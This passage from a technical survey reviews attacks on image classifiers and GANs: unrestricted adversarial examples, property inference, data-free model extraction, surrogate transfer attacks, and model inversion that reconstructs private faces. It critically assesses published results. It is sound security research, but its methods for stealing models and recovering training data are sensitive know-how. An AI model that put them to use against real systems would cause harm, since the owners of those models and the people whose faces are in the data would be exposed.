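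The failures were concentrated in the digit 1. In the attacks on the two certified models, people recognised only 48.3% and 57.3% of the intended 1s, but at least 80% of every other digit. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so there may be few ways to alter it that fool a classifier and still leave it a 1. Without the 1s, the overall rates would have been 90.8% and 92.3%.

A majority vote also hides disagreement among the workers. All five agreed on only about half of the pictures, with some variation between datasets. A picture counts as a full success in the table even if two of the five workers misread it, though the classifier's mistake is then more understandable.

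### Retraining the generator against the target

A search has to be repeated for every picture. To avoid this, several researchers retrained a class-conditional generator so that its ordinary output would fool the target model. *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (Tsai, 2018) gave the generator both the true class and the target class, and added the target model's loss to the usual GAN objective. *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net* (Yu, Song and Lu, 2019) applied a similar method to clothing pictures. Its generator produced pullovers that the classifier took for coats, but it did poorly when the two classes had different outlines, such as trousers and sneakers.

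Such a generator must both produce realistic pictures and fool the classifier, and these goals conflict. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) measured the conflict by comparing the gradients of the GAN loss and the attack loss. When they trained a generator from scratch on both losses, the gradients became nearly opposite, so almost any step towards fooling the classifier made the picture less realistic. Starting from an already trained GAN reduced the conflict considerably.

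All three teams also kept the attack loss from dominating training. Tsai counted it only for images that did not yet fool the target model. Without that rule, 1s and 7s meant to be classified as 2s developed spots at the top and bottom and began to look like 2s. Yu and colleagues returned to ordinary GAN training at regular intervals, and Dunn and colleagues did so at random steps.

Tsai reports a 64.2% success rate against the adversarially trained network of the MNIST challenge, where PGD with 50 restarts reached 10.4%. He acknowledges that he did not apply the challenge's limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel. He printed 100 random samples for readers to judge but did not count how many showed the right digit, so 64.2% is best read as an upper bound on the success rate.

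Dunn and colleagues attacked Kolter and Wong's certified network, kept the pictures that fooled it, and asked crowd workers which digit each one showed. The answer matched the intended digit 80% of the time, or 90% when the target was an undefended network. The 80% is somewhat below Song and colleagues' 88.8%, but each picture takes only one pass through the generator, which Dunn and colleagues say is 400 to 2,000 times less work than Song and colleagues' method.

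Another advantage of retraining is that the attacker can repeat it. Dunn and colleagues added 80,000 generated examples to a classifier's training data and trained it until it classified almost all of them correctly. They then retrained the generator against the improved classifier. After 30 such rounds, the generator could still fool the classifier more than 80% of the time. By contrast, adversarial training quickly defeated Song and colleagues' attack, whose generator never changes.

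Dunn and colleagues retrained BigGAN, a large published generator, on ImageNet, and it fooled a classifier more than 99% of the time after only 40 steps. For attacks aimed at a chosen class, a standard score of picture quality typically fell from 70 to 12. They did not have people label these pictures, and at that quality many of the labels are probably wrong.

### AT-GAN

AT-GAN takes a different approach to keeping the label. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, first trained a class-conditional generator $G_0$ in the normal way. They then made a copy, $G_a$, and trained it to minimise

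$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(f(G_a(z,y)), y_t)\big] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\|G_0(z,y) + \rho - G_a(z,y)\|_2\big].$$

The first term is the target model's loss for the wrong label $y_t$. The second term keeps each picture from $G_a$ close to the one that the original generator $G_0$ produces from the same latent vector and label, apart from a little random noise $\rho$. If $G_0$ produces a 3 and $G_a$ changes it only slightly, the result should still be a 3.

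The table shows attack success rates against models adversarially trained with an iterated attack such as PGD.

| Target model | PGD | Song and colleagues' search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 5.9% | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| MNIST, model D | 81.1% | 44.5% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, model A | 30.2% | 82.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, ResNet | 10.5% | 90.6% | 98.5% |

PGD was often slightly better than AT-GAN against undefended models, reaching a 100% success rate on three of the four MNIST networks. AT-GAN took 0.2 seconds to produce 1,000 digits, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for the search.

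The column for the search is hard to interpret. Song and colleagues' procedure restarts until it succeeds, so its success rate before any human check should be 100%. Wang and colleagues presumably stopped it early or counted differently. They also object that the search depends on human evaluation, but AT-GAN needs human evaluation too, and they report no such evaluation.

They instead offer a theorem that the adversarial pictures follow almost the same distribution as ordinary ones when $G_a$ stays close enough to $G_0$. The proof wrongly assumes that similar pictures imply similar probability densities. For example, a generator that always outputs 0.500 and a copy that always outputs 0.501 are very close, but they have no output in common, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure used in the theorem, is infinite. Moving $G_a$ ever closer to $G_0$ is also of little use to an attacker,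 because its pictures become ordinary digits, which the target model classifies correctly.

### Correcting a success rate for wrong labels

Dunn and colleagues criticise AT-GAN for assuming that every generated picture shows the intended class. The assumption matters more than a generator's low error rate suggests, because an attack selects exactly those pictures on which the target model and the intended label disagree. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit 1% of the time and the target model misreads 2% of proper digits. Out of 10,000 samples:

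| | Number | Target model disagrees with the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Generator drew the right digit | 9,900 | 198 |
| Generator drew the wrong digit | 100 | About 100 |

The attacker collects 298 apparent successes, but 100 are the generator's mistakes, so only 66% are genuine. This share falls as the target model becomes more accurate. With an error rate of 0.2%, only 20 of 120 apparent successes would be genuine. Dunn and colleagues drew samples from a GAN that they had not retrained and kept those that the certified network seemed to misclassify. Workers confirmed the intended digit for 66% of them. Retraining the GAN raised the share to 80%, presumably because it produced many more genuine errors.

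The corrected success rate is the published rate multiplied by the share of successful pictures that people give the intended label. AT-GAN's published rate against model A is 91.4%. Nobody measured the share for AT-GAN, but if it were 80%, as for Dunn and colleagues' generator, the corrected rate would be about 73%. Song and colleagues obtained 85.2% with human checking against a similarly trained network, so AT-GAN's apparent lead could disappear. However, AT-GAN's second loss term may keep its share above 80%.

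The owner of the target model needs a different figure. If the 86 pictures that failed to fool the model all showed the right digit, there were 731 + 86 = 817 valid pictures, and the model got 89% of them wrong. Wrong labels therefore reduce the attacker's yield a good deal while hardly changing the verdict on the model. (Some of the discarded pictures may also be real errors, such as an intended 3 that came out as an 8 and that the model called a 5.)

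The correction can be far larger. Dunn and colleagues cite an attack by Mahmood Sharif and colleagues in which a digit generator succeeded against a defended classifier 8.34% of the time. The rate fell to 0.83% when digits that people probably would not have understood were removed.

Aiming for a particular wrong class probably adds to the risk, as the spots on Tsai's digits suggest. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which studies generators of perturbations, describes targeted noise as implanting features of the target class in the picture. Earlier generators received the target class as a one-dimensional list of numbers, and their noise often contained only fragments of that class. The 2025 method supplies the class as a two-dimensional array, which keeps spatial information, so the noise contains more complete features and transfers better to other models.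 These features stay faint because the size of the perturbation is limited, but a generator that draws whole pictures has no such limit, so aiming for an 8 can turn a 3 into a real 8.

### Inferring who was in the training data

Generating samples and classifying them can also reveal something about the GAN itself. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, set out to learn what share of a GAN's training data had some trait, such as the share of men among the faces. The owner may regard this as a trade secret, while an auditor may want it to check for bias. The GAN is the victim here, and the attacker needs only its output:

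1. Obtain samples from the generator.
2. Classify each one with a property classifier, for example one that distinguishes men from women.
3. Take the proportion among the samples as an estimate of the proportion in the training data.

In the simplest version the samples are random. If the attacker can choose the latent vectors, Zhou and colleagues propose choosing informative ones to save queries. The attacker trains $M$ GANs of the same design, called shadow models, on data with known proportions $P_k$, and looks for one set of latent vectors that gives the right answer on all of them:

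$$\min_{z_1, \dots, z_n} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}\big(\phi(\{f_P(G_k(z_i))\}_{i=1}^n), P_k\big).$$

Here $f_P$ is the property classifier, $\phi$ turns its outputs into a proportion, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. Zhou and colleagues used 100 shadow models and 100 latent vectors. For each trait they attacked 40 GANs, each trained on data in which 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% of cases had the trait. The table gives the average error in percentage points for three of their five tasks.

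| Trait | 20,000 random samples | 100 chosen latent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Men among celebrity faces | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Young people among Asian faces | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| High earners among census records | 2.9 | 4.5 |

Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 12 points. Random sampling clearly beats that for celebrities and census records, but for two of the three traits the chosen vectors are only slightly better than the constant guess. It is also unclear why one set of vectors should work for different GANs, since nothing makes separately trained generators put men in the same part of the latent space. Zhou and colleagues found that, with fewer than about 150 samples, chosen vectors usually beat the same number of random ones, except for the celebrity faces. The attacker has to train 100 GANs to save a few thousand queries, which makes sense only if queries are expensive or likely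 to attract attention.

Most of the remaining error can come from the property classifier. In one test, men made up 30% of the training data, but the attack's estimate was 59%. The classifier, which Zhou and colleagues had downloaded ready-made, gave an estimate of 56% on the real training photographs, so the GAN added only about 3 percentage points to the error.

An attacker who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them. The age classifier was about 80% accurate. If it is equally accurate for young and older people, and 30% of the people are young, it will label 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of them as young. Subtracting the false-positive rate and rescaling gives (0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 30%. Without this correction, the classifier's errors would shift the estimate by an average of 4.8 percentage points over the five proportions tested, about half the error that Zhou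 and colleagues report for age.

They also used the inferred proportion to improve membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a given person's record was in the training data. When 70% of the training faces are women, a woman is more likely to be a member, so they required less evidence to call a woman a member and more to call a man one. The attack's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This gain depends on the comparison group, because knowing a person's sex would not help if women also made up 70% of the non-members.

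An owner can hide a proportion in the training data by adding data to change the mix. In a test on digits, the attack then recovered an estimate closer to the altered mix than to the original. The added data may make the GAN perform worse. The owner can also filter the generator's output to show a false mix, but only if the attacker has to use a service the owner controls.

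## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

Many of the attacks described so far assume the attacker has the target model's gradients, matching pictures, or both. Someone attacking a commercial service may have neither. Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, reviewed 86 papers on attacks against models such as GANs and found that the attacker's knowledge of the target greatly affects an attack's performance. For classifiers, several teams have measured how much worse an attack performs when the attacker lacks gradients, training data, knowledge of the model's purpose, or the ability to send queries.

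### Without gradients

AdvGAN needs the target model's gradients while its generator is training. Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees only the target model's outputs. This attacker queries the target model $b$ with ordinary pictures and trains a surrogate $f$ to give the same outputs, a technique called distillation. The surrogate minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x \, H\big(f(x), b(x)\big),$$

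where the cross-entropy $H$ is lowest when the two models' probabilities match. The attacker then trains AdvGAN's generator against the surrogate and tries its pictures on the target model.

In static distillation, the surrogate stays fixed from then on. Dynamic distillation trains the surrogate and the generator in turn:

1. Keep the surrogate fixed, and update the generator and discriminator with AdvGAN's three losses.
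2. Keep the generator fixed, perturb the pictures with it, and query the target model with the results.
3. Update the surrogate to match the target model's outputs on both the original and the perturbed pictures, then return to step 1.

The table shows the attack success rates.

| Target model | Fixed surrogate | Retrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
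| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The fixed surrogate was trained only on ordinary pictures. Two networks can agree on almost every ordinary digit and still classify a perturbed one differently, and the generator is trained to find perturbations that the surrogate handles badly. Suppose it finds a faint pattern that makes the surrogate classify 1,000 pictures of a 3 as 8s, but the target model still classifies 700 of them as 3s. In dynamic distillation, the surrogate trains on those 700 pictures, labelled as 3s, and stops responding to the pattern. The generator then has to find another pattern, and the process repeats until it finds patterns that also fool the target model.

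The surrogate had the same architecture as model C, which probably explains why even the fixed version did well against that model.

Xiao and colleagues' black-box attack still depends on transfer, although they say it does not, because the generator learns only from the surrogate and its pictures have to work on another model. The queries make the transfer much more reliable. Every round needs new queries, but they do not report how many the attack took. Their attacker also had pictures from the same dataset as the target model's, so it lacked access to the target's gradients but little else.

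Unexpectedly, perturbations made without gradients fooled adversarially trained versions of model B more often (10.3% to 12.2% of the time) than those made with gradients (5.8% to 7.2%). A generator trained against a constantly changing surrogate may learn patterns that are less specific to one network. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, however, the perturbations made with gradients did slightly better.

### How much matching data is worth

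*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts attackers by whether they have data from the target model's own field, data from another field, or no data. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, measured the difference. They queried a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate with several kinds of pictures and trained a copy on its answers:

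| Pictures used as queries | Best accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10 | 93.5% |
| SVHN house numbers | 66.6% |
| MNIST digits | 37.2% |

House numbers were much easier to learn, and random noise was enough to train a copy that read more than 84% of SVHN correctly. In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) used noise to train copies that reached 77.7% accuracy on SVHN but only 10.0% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. An attacker can therefore do without matching data when the task is easy, but needs a better source of queries than noise when it is hard.

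### A generator that invents the queries

Both teams used a generator $G$ as that source. The attacker sends each generated picture $G(z)$ to the target model $T$ and to the copy $S$. The copy learns to agree with the target model, while the generator learns to produce pictures on which they disagree:

$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L\big(T(G(z)), S(G(z))\big)\big].$$

Kariyappa and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure the disagreement $L$. If the target model and the copy both give a picture a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, $L$ is zero and the copy has nothing to learn from that picture. If the copy gives 60% and 40% instead, $L$ is 0.23, and the generator is rewarded for making more such pictures. The target model and the copy together replace a GAN's discriminator. The pictures need not show anything recognisable, because nothing compares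 them with real ones.

Training the generator requires the gradient of $L$, part of which runs through the target model, so the attacker has to estimate that part from queries. A generator has millions of parameters, too many to estimate the effect of each. Both teams instead estimate how $L$ responds to changes in the picture, which for CIFAR-10 has only 3,072 numbers, and compute the rest of the gradient exactly, because the generator belongs to the attacker. As in the score-based diffusion attack, the attacker changes the picture slightly in $m$ random directions and averages the directions, weighting each by the change in $L$. This takes $m + 1$ queries, one for the unchanged picture and one for each direction.

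Kariyappa and colleagues used ten directions and batches of 128 pictures, and updated the generator once for every five updates of the copy. Each round took 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries, so their budget of 30 million queries allowed about 14,600 rounds. Estimating gradients took more than two thirds of the queries. The copy also trained repeatedly on stored pictures and answers from earlier rounds, which required no new queries and raised its accuracy by 7.3% on average.

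Truong and colleagues needed only one direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a single random direction has an average cosine similarity of about 0.014 with the true gradient, so the estimate is almost worthless. But it leaves 71% of the queries for training the copy, compared with 31% when there are ten directions. The copy reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10 million queries with one direction and after 20 million with ten. When Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half the time, accuracy never rose above 20%. A very weak hint is evidently enough, as long as it points the right way on average. (Kariyappa and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where using fewer than ten directions made the copy worse.)

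The other change Truong and colleagues made was to the measure of disagreement. As the copy improves, the gradient of the Kullback-Leibler divergence shrinks towards zero, and the generator stops learning. They used the sum of absolute differences between the two models' logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} |v_i - s_i|.$$

The gradient of an absolute difference does not shrink as the difference gets smaller. An attacker who sees only probabilities can approximate the logits by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of those logarithms, because a network's logits usually average close to zero. For probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, this gives 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Switching to the absolute difference raised the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 88.1%.

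Kariyappa and colleagues used 30 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, and their copy reached 89.9% accuracy, against 92.3% for the original. Truong and colleagues reached 88.1% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries. On SVHN, they needed 2 million to reach 95.2%, a point below the original.

Kariyappa and colleagues also measured how much the attacker's missing knowledge matters. Giving the attacker the target model's real gradients improved the copy's accuracy by 3.8% on average with smaller query budgets, but hardly at all with 30 million queries. Giving the attacker 100 real training images reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of between 2 and 24, which can save millions of queries.

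Researchers have since applied the method beyond images. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites work that used invented queries to copy recommender systems, and *FlowGuard* (2026) deals with such attacks on intrusion detectors for energy systems.

### Later reruns and the problem of when to stop

Other teams have had trouble reproducing these accuracies. When Truong and colleagues reimplemented Kariyappa and colleagues' attack from the published description, their best copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 45.6% accuracy. Truong and colleagues reported 89.9% for their own attack with 30 million queries, but Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, got 59.1% from it with the same number of queries.

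Tuning may explain part of the gap. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their query budgets leave out the queries needed to choose settings, and that accuracy can be sensitive to those settings. An attacker who ran the full attack with ten different settings would need 200 million queries, as well as real pictures to see which setting was best.

Another part may come from assuming that the attacker knows the range of pixel values the target model expects. The generator produces values between −1 and 1, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the experiments with DisGUIDE, an earlier attack, had scaled the target model's data to the same range. They removed this advantage from all the attacks they tested, since an attacker would rarely know a hidden model's range. They did not measure how much difference it made.

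Nguyen and colleagues' attacker sees only the top label, which rules out the gradient estimate above, because a tiny change to a picture almost never changes its label. Like DisGUIDE, their attack trains two copies of the target model and trains the generator to produce pictures on which the copies disagree. If one copy labels a picture "cat" and the other "dog", at least one of them must differ from the target. The attacker owns both copies, so training the generator requires no queries to the target, and every query goes into training the copies.

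A copy trained in this way can get worse as well as better, because the generator keeps changing the kind of pictures it makes. In one DisGUIDE run, the copy was 51.4% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. Someone with test pictures could keep the most accurate version, but an attacker without data cannot tell which version that is.

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, MetaDFME, makes the generator change more slowly. In each round, a temporary version of the generator takes two training steps and produces the queries. The permanent generator, with parameters $\theta$, then moves only part of the way towards the temporary version $\hat{\theta}$:

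$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\hat{\theta} - \theta).$$

With 10 million queries, MetaDFME's final copy was 85.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.8% for DisGUIDE's copy and 95.6% for the original model. On CIFAR-100, MetaDFME's copy reached 56.4%, compared with 50.2% for DisGUIDE's and 77.3% for the original. These final figures depend on where the run ended. Averaged over the last quarter of the CIFAR-10 attack, MetaDFME's lead over DisGUIDE was 2.0 points instead of 3.4. Its lead was larger in the second quarter, when it averaged 76.4% and DisGUIDE averaged 61.2%.

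### From a copy to an attack

An attacker who wants to fool the target model, not replace it, can use the copy as a surrogate for a transfer attack. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, trained a surrogate for this purpose. They were concerned that a generator without real data might produce only a few classes, so they gave it a separate branch for each class $n$ and trained it to minimise

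$$e^{-d(T,S)} + \alpha \, H\big(S(G(z,n)), n\big).$$

The first term falls as the distance $d$ between the outputs of the target model $T$ and the surrogate $S$ grows. The second term falls when the surrogate assigns pictures from branch $n$ to class $n$. It uses the surrogate's classifications because using the target model's, though ideal, would require the target's gradients.

On MNIST, the surrogate was 97.8% accurate when the target model returned probabilities and 84.0% accurate when it returned only the top label. Iterated FGSM examples computed on these surrogates fooled the target model 96.4% and 64.6% of the time, respectively. Examples computed on a network trained on the real MNIST training set, without any queries to the target model, fooled it 85.7% of the time. Access to the target model's probabilities can therefore help an attacker more than access to the original training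 data.

The CIFAR-10 surrogate was only 25.2% accurate, yet its examples fooled the target model 59.7% of the time, about as often as those from a network trained on the real data. Even a poor classifier can apparently supply the direction in which an attack needs to change a picture. The success rate depended heavily on the surrogate's architecture. Against a VGG-16, it was 93.1% with the closely related VGG-13 and 31.7% with a ResNet-18. Knowing or guessing the target model's architecture may therefore help an attacker more than having its training data.

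Zhou and colleagues also attacked a model hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and 98.4% of their examples succeeded when they could see only its top label. The model was the MNIST example from an Azure tutorial, with an accuracy of 91.9%, so they were attacking a simple classifier remotely, not a commercial product. The perturbations were as large overall as changing every pixel of a digit by 0.17.

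Training DaST's surrogate took 20 million queries. An attack that searches separately for each picture succeeded every time on the same target model with about 670 queries per picture. DaST therefore saves queries only for an attacker who wants to alter more than about 30,000 pictures. Its stopping rule monitors the surrogate's accuracy and attack success, and measuring accuracy requires labelled real pictures, which this attacker is not supposed to have.

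### Replacing queries with a pretrained model

A generator that starts from random weights produces noise, so the copy learns little from its first queries. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) replaces it with Stable Diffusion, which produces realistic pictures from the start. The attack searches a small part of the latent space for pictures on which the target model's prediction is uncertain, then sends the target a cluster of similar pictures around each one. After 2,000 queries, the copy agreed with an SVHN classifier on 52.1% of pictures, over 16% better than the best GAN-based attack.

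That is a good result for 2,000 queries, but the copy is still poor. The description of the attack is also inconsistent. The search measures the target model's uncertainty from its probabilities, but in the experiments the model is assumed to return only the top label, so the measured uncertainty is always zero.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, use the names of the classes. They ask a diffusion model for "a photo of a" church, parachute or whatever else the target model recognises, and train a surrogate on the results. They then label some of the pictures by querying the target model and continue training. On CIFAR-10, where the target model was 93.9% accurate:

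| Queries | Accuracy of the surrogate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% |
| 5,000 | 81.5% |
| 200,000 | 87.9% |

DisGUIDE reached 12.6% accuracy with 5,000 queries, but it was designed to use millions. Nguyen and colleagues' run of DisGUIDE is a more informative comparison, and it reached 81.8% on a similar target with 10 million queries. An attacker using ten class names and a public image generator reached nearly the same accuracy without any queries.

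Thesia and Suthar call their attack data-free, and Shi and colleagues say that theirs uses no real data. The attackers collect no real data themselves, but Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of photographs that includes cats, ships and lorries. It would presumably be much less useful against a model that inspects circuit boards. A surrogate trained with no queries is an independent classifier for the same task, not a copy of the target, so it has not learned the target's particular mistakes. When Shi and colleagues used 150,000 queries, iterated FGSM examples from their surrogate fooled the CIFAR-10 target 70.8% of the time.

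### Without knowing the task

Class names are usually easy to get, because most services return them with every answer. An attacker who has stolen a model file or broken into a private interface may see only numbered outputs. Gu and Chen (2022), in *GAN-based Domain Inference Attack*, consider an attacker who knows the size of the input pictures and the number of classes and can see the output probabilities, but does not know whether the model recognises faces, digits or clothes. The attacker collects datasets from several candidate fields and tests each one:

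1. Train a Wasserstein GAN on the candidate dataset and save a copy of it.
2. Continue training the GAN with an extra loss from the target model.
3. Generate pictures with both the saved and the retrained versions, and measure the distance between the two sets.
4. Rank the candidates, with the smallest distance first.

In the second step, the training minimises

$$-D(G(z)) + \lambda\big(-\log \max_k T_k(G(z))\big).$$

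The first term keeps the pictures realistic for the candidate field. The second is small when the target model $T$ gives any one class a high probability. If the target model was trained on faces and the candidate dataset also contains faces, the model should already be confident about the generated pictures, so the second term changes little. If the candidate dataset contains shoes, the generator has to distort the shoe pictures to make the model confident. Comparing the retrained GAN with its saved version, instead of with the real dataset, prevents poor GAN training from being mistaken for a poorly matched field.

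Gu and Chen used eight datasets, converted to small greyscale images with seven classes each. They trained the target model on each dataset in turn and used the other seven as candidates. The attack's ranking was close to the true order of similarity for simple data such as digits but less reliable for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, probably because the GANs produced poor images of them. Model inversion worked better with the top-ranked dataset than with the second or third, and the gain over using no extra data reached 30 percentage points.

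The choice of candidates made the task easier because every target model had a closely related dataset among the seven. The datasets included MNIST and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of faces, and Fashion-MNIST and another set of clothes. The method always ranks some dataset first, even if none is related to the target model, and Gu and Chen do not offer a threshold for rejecting them all.

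### Without queries or matching pictures

An attacker who cannot query the target model depends on a surrogate that has never been compared with it. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) also denied the attacker pictures of the kind the target classifies. They trained perturbation generators on paintings, cartoons or medical images and then used them on ImageNet photographs. The training loss compares the surrogate's outputs for the original and perturbed versions of each picture. It rewards a change in output, so it needs no correct label. With changes of up to 10 of 255 brightness levels, the best success rate was about 99%.

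The experiment shows that a generator can learn which patterns disturb ImageNet classifiers without seeing the kind of picture it will later alter. The attack still relied on some knowledge of the target model's field, because the surrogates were themselves ImageNet classifiers and had been trained on the matching data. Anyone can download a suitable surrogate for a well-known task, but getting one for a private task may be the hardest part of the attack.

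The owner of a model has the reverse problem of predicting how well attacks from unknown surrogates will transfer. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every possible surrogate is infeasible and propose choosing a few by their similarity to the model. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is based on whether two networks treat the same inputs as alike. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and most pairs of image classifiers score between 0.32 and 0.57. The owner would attack at least three surrogates, including at least one that scores above about 0.55 and one below about 0.35, and estimate the overall risk from the results by regression.

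Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, so nobody knows how accurate such an estimate would be. They argue for infeasibility partly from a hardness result for a different kind of model, but their conclusion is reasonable because there is no limit to the number of possible surrogates. A larger problem is that their surrogates stay fixed during the attack. With a fixed surrogate, Xiao and colleagues' attack fooled the CIFAR-10 ResNet 10.3% of the time, and an owner who had tested only that surrogate would have badly underestimated an attacker able to retrain it. At best, the estimate could apply only to attackers who send no queries.

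### Access, data, queries and success

The table lists the main results. "Success" means the attack success rate, and "copy" means the copied model's accuracy, with the original's accuracy in brackets.

| Experiment | Access to the target model | Data or other help | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, with gradients | Gradients during training | Matching pictures | Not reported | Success 94.7%, CIFAR-10 |
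| Xiao and colleagues, fixed surrogate | Outputs | Matching pictures | Not reported | Success 10.3%, CIFAR-10 |
| Xiao and colleagues, retrained surrogate | Outputs | Matching pictures | Not reported | Success 78.5%, CIFAR-10 |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | Probabilities | None | 30 million | Copy 89.9% (92.3%), CIFAR-10 |
| Truong and colleagues | Probabilities | None | 20 million | Copy 88.1% (95.5%), CIFAR-10 |
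| Nguyen and colleagues | Top label | None | 10 million | Copy 85.2% (95.6%), CIFAR-10 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Azure | Top label | None for training | 20 million | Success 98.4%, MNIST |
| Shi and colleagues | None | Class names, diffusion model | 0 | Copy 80.6% (93.9%), CIFAR-10 |
| Gu and Chen | Probabilities | Datasets from other fields | Not reported | A ranking of likely fields |
| Naseer and colleagues | None | Unrelated pictures, ImageNet surrogate | 0 | Success up to about 99%, ImageNet |

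The rows of the table cannot be ranked against one another. A copy's accuracy is a poor guide to how often attacks built on it succeed, as Zhou and colleagues' poor CIFAR-10 surrogate shows. Xiao and colleagues counted a success only when the target model gave the specific wrong answer they had chosen, while the Azure figure includes any wrong answer. The target models and the permitted changes to the pictures also differ, and the query counts exclude any failed runs and tuning. Reruns by Truong and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues changed individual results by 30 to 44 points, far more than the differences between the copying attacks in the table.

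## Experiments that reconstruct training data from a classifier

A copied model behaves like the original but doesn't reveal the original's training data. Model inversion tries to reconstruct that data. Suppose a company trains a face recogniser on photographs of its staff, and an attacker steals the model file, which identifies each employee only by an output number. The attacker wants to find out what employee 412 looks like.

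### Searching for a face instead of pixels

The simplest attack starts from random pixels and follows the gradient until the model gives the target person a high probability. This method had produced blurry faces from shallow networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried it on three deep face recognisers in *The Secret Revealer*, but got meaningless patterns. The recognisers labelled these patterns as the target people, but a separate face classifier matched none of the patterns to those people. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and far more of the combinations that a deep network labels as the target person look like static than like a face.

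Zhang and colleagues therefore searched the latent space of a GAN. Their attack, GMI, needs white-box access and a collection of public faces, none of which has to belong to anyone the model recognises:

1. Train a Wasserstein GAN on the public faces.
2. Draw a random latent vector $z$ and adjust it for 1,500 steps by gradient descent.
3. Repeat from five starting points and keep the result that the target model most strongly assigns to the person.

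The quantity to minimise in the second step has two parts:

$$\underbrace{-D(G(z))}_{\text{prior loss}} \; \underbrace{-\,\lambda \log C_y(G(z))}_{\text{identity loss}}.$$

The prior loss is low when the critic $D$ scores the picture as realistic. The identity loss is low when the target model gives the person $y$ a high probability $C_y$. Zhang and colleagues set the identity loss's weight $\lambda$ to 100, so raising that probability from 10% to 90% lowers the total loss unless the critic's score falls by more than 220. With so large a weight, the picture keeps looking like a face mainly because of the generator.

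A generator trained only for realism might produce faces that all look alike to the target model, which would leave the search without a direction. Training therefore also rewards the generator when different latent vectors give pictures that differ in the target model's internal features $F$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_1,z_2}\left[\frac{\|F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2))\|}{\|z_1 - z_2\|}\right].$$

The target models were trained to recognise 1,000 people from 30,000 CelebA photographs, and the GAN was trained on photographs of other people. Attack accuracy, the usual measure in this field, is the share of reconstructions that a second classifier identifies as the intended person. It was 28% for a VGG16, 44% for a ResNet-152 and 46% for face.evoLVe, a stronger face recogniser. Random guessing would give 0.1%. A GAN that generated faces without using the target model scored 0%, so the identities came from the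 target.

An attacker may also have a photograph with the middle of the face blocked out. GMI then reached 78% to 82%, but a network that only filled the gap with a plausible face reached 34%, because much can be learned from the visible part.

### What later attacks changed

In GMI the target model has little influence on the generator's training. KED-MI, which Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, gives it more. The target model first labels every public face with its probabilities for the private identities. The discriminator is trained to predict these probabilities as well as detect fakes, and the generator gets an extra reward for faces that the target model classifies with high confidence. The attacker then searches for a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ instead of a single latent vector, and can draw several faces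 of the same person from $G(\sigma\epsilon + \mu)$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise.

KED-MI reached 72% accuracy against a VGG16 trained on CelebA, compared with 21% for GMI. Predicting the target model's labels raised GMI's accuracy to 35%, and adding the reward for confidence raised it to 43%. Searching for a distribution, without the other two changes, raised it to 47%.

KED-MI needs a new GAN for each target model. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) instead used a publicly available StyleGAN2 without adapting it to the target. The attack, PPA, generates 2,000 random faces, selects the 200 that the target model scores as most like the person, and improves each one. It then randomly crops and resizes each result 100 times and keeps the 50 results whose scores stay highest, on the assumption that only a real likeness will still score well. This selection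 raised accuracy from 80% to 94% in one test.

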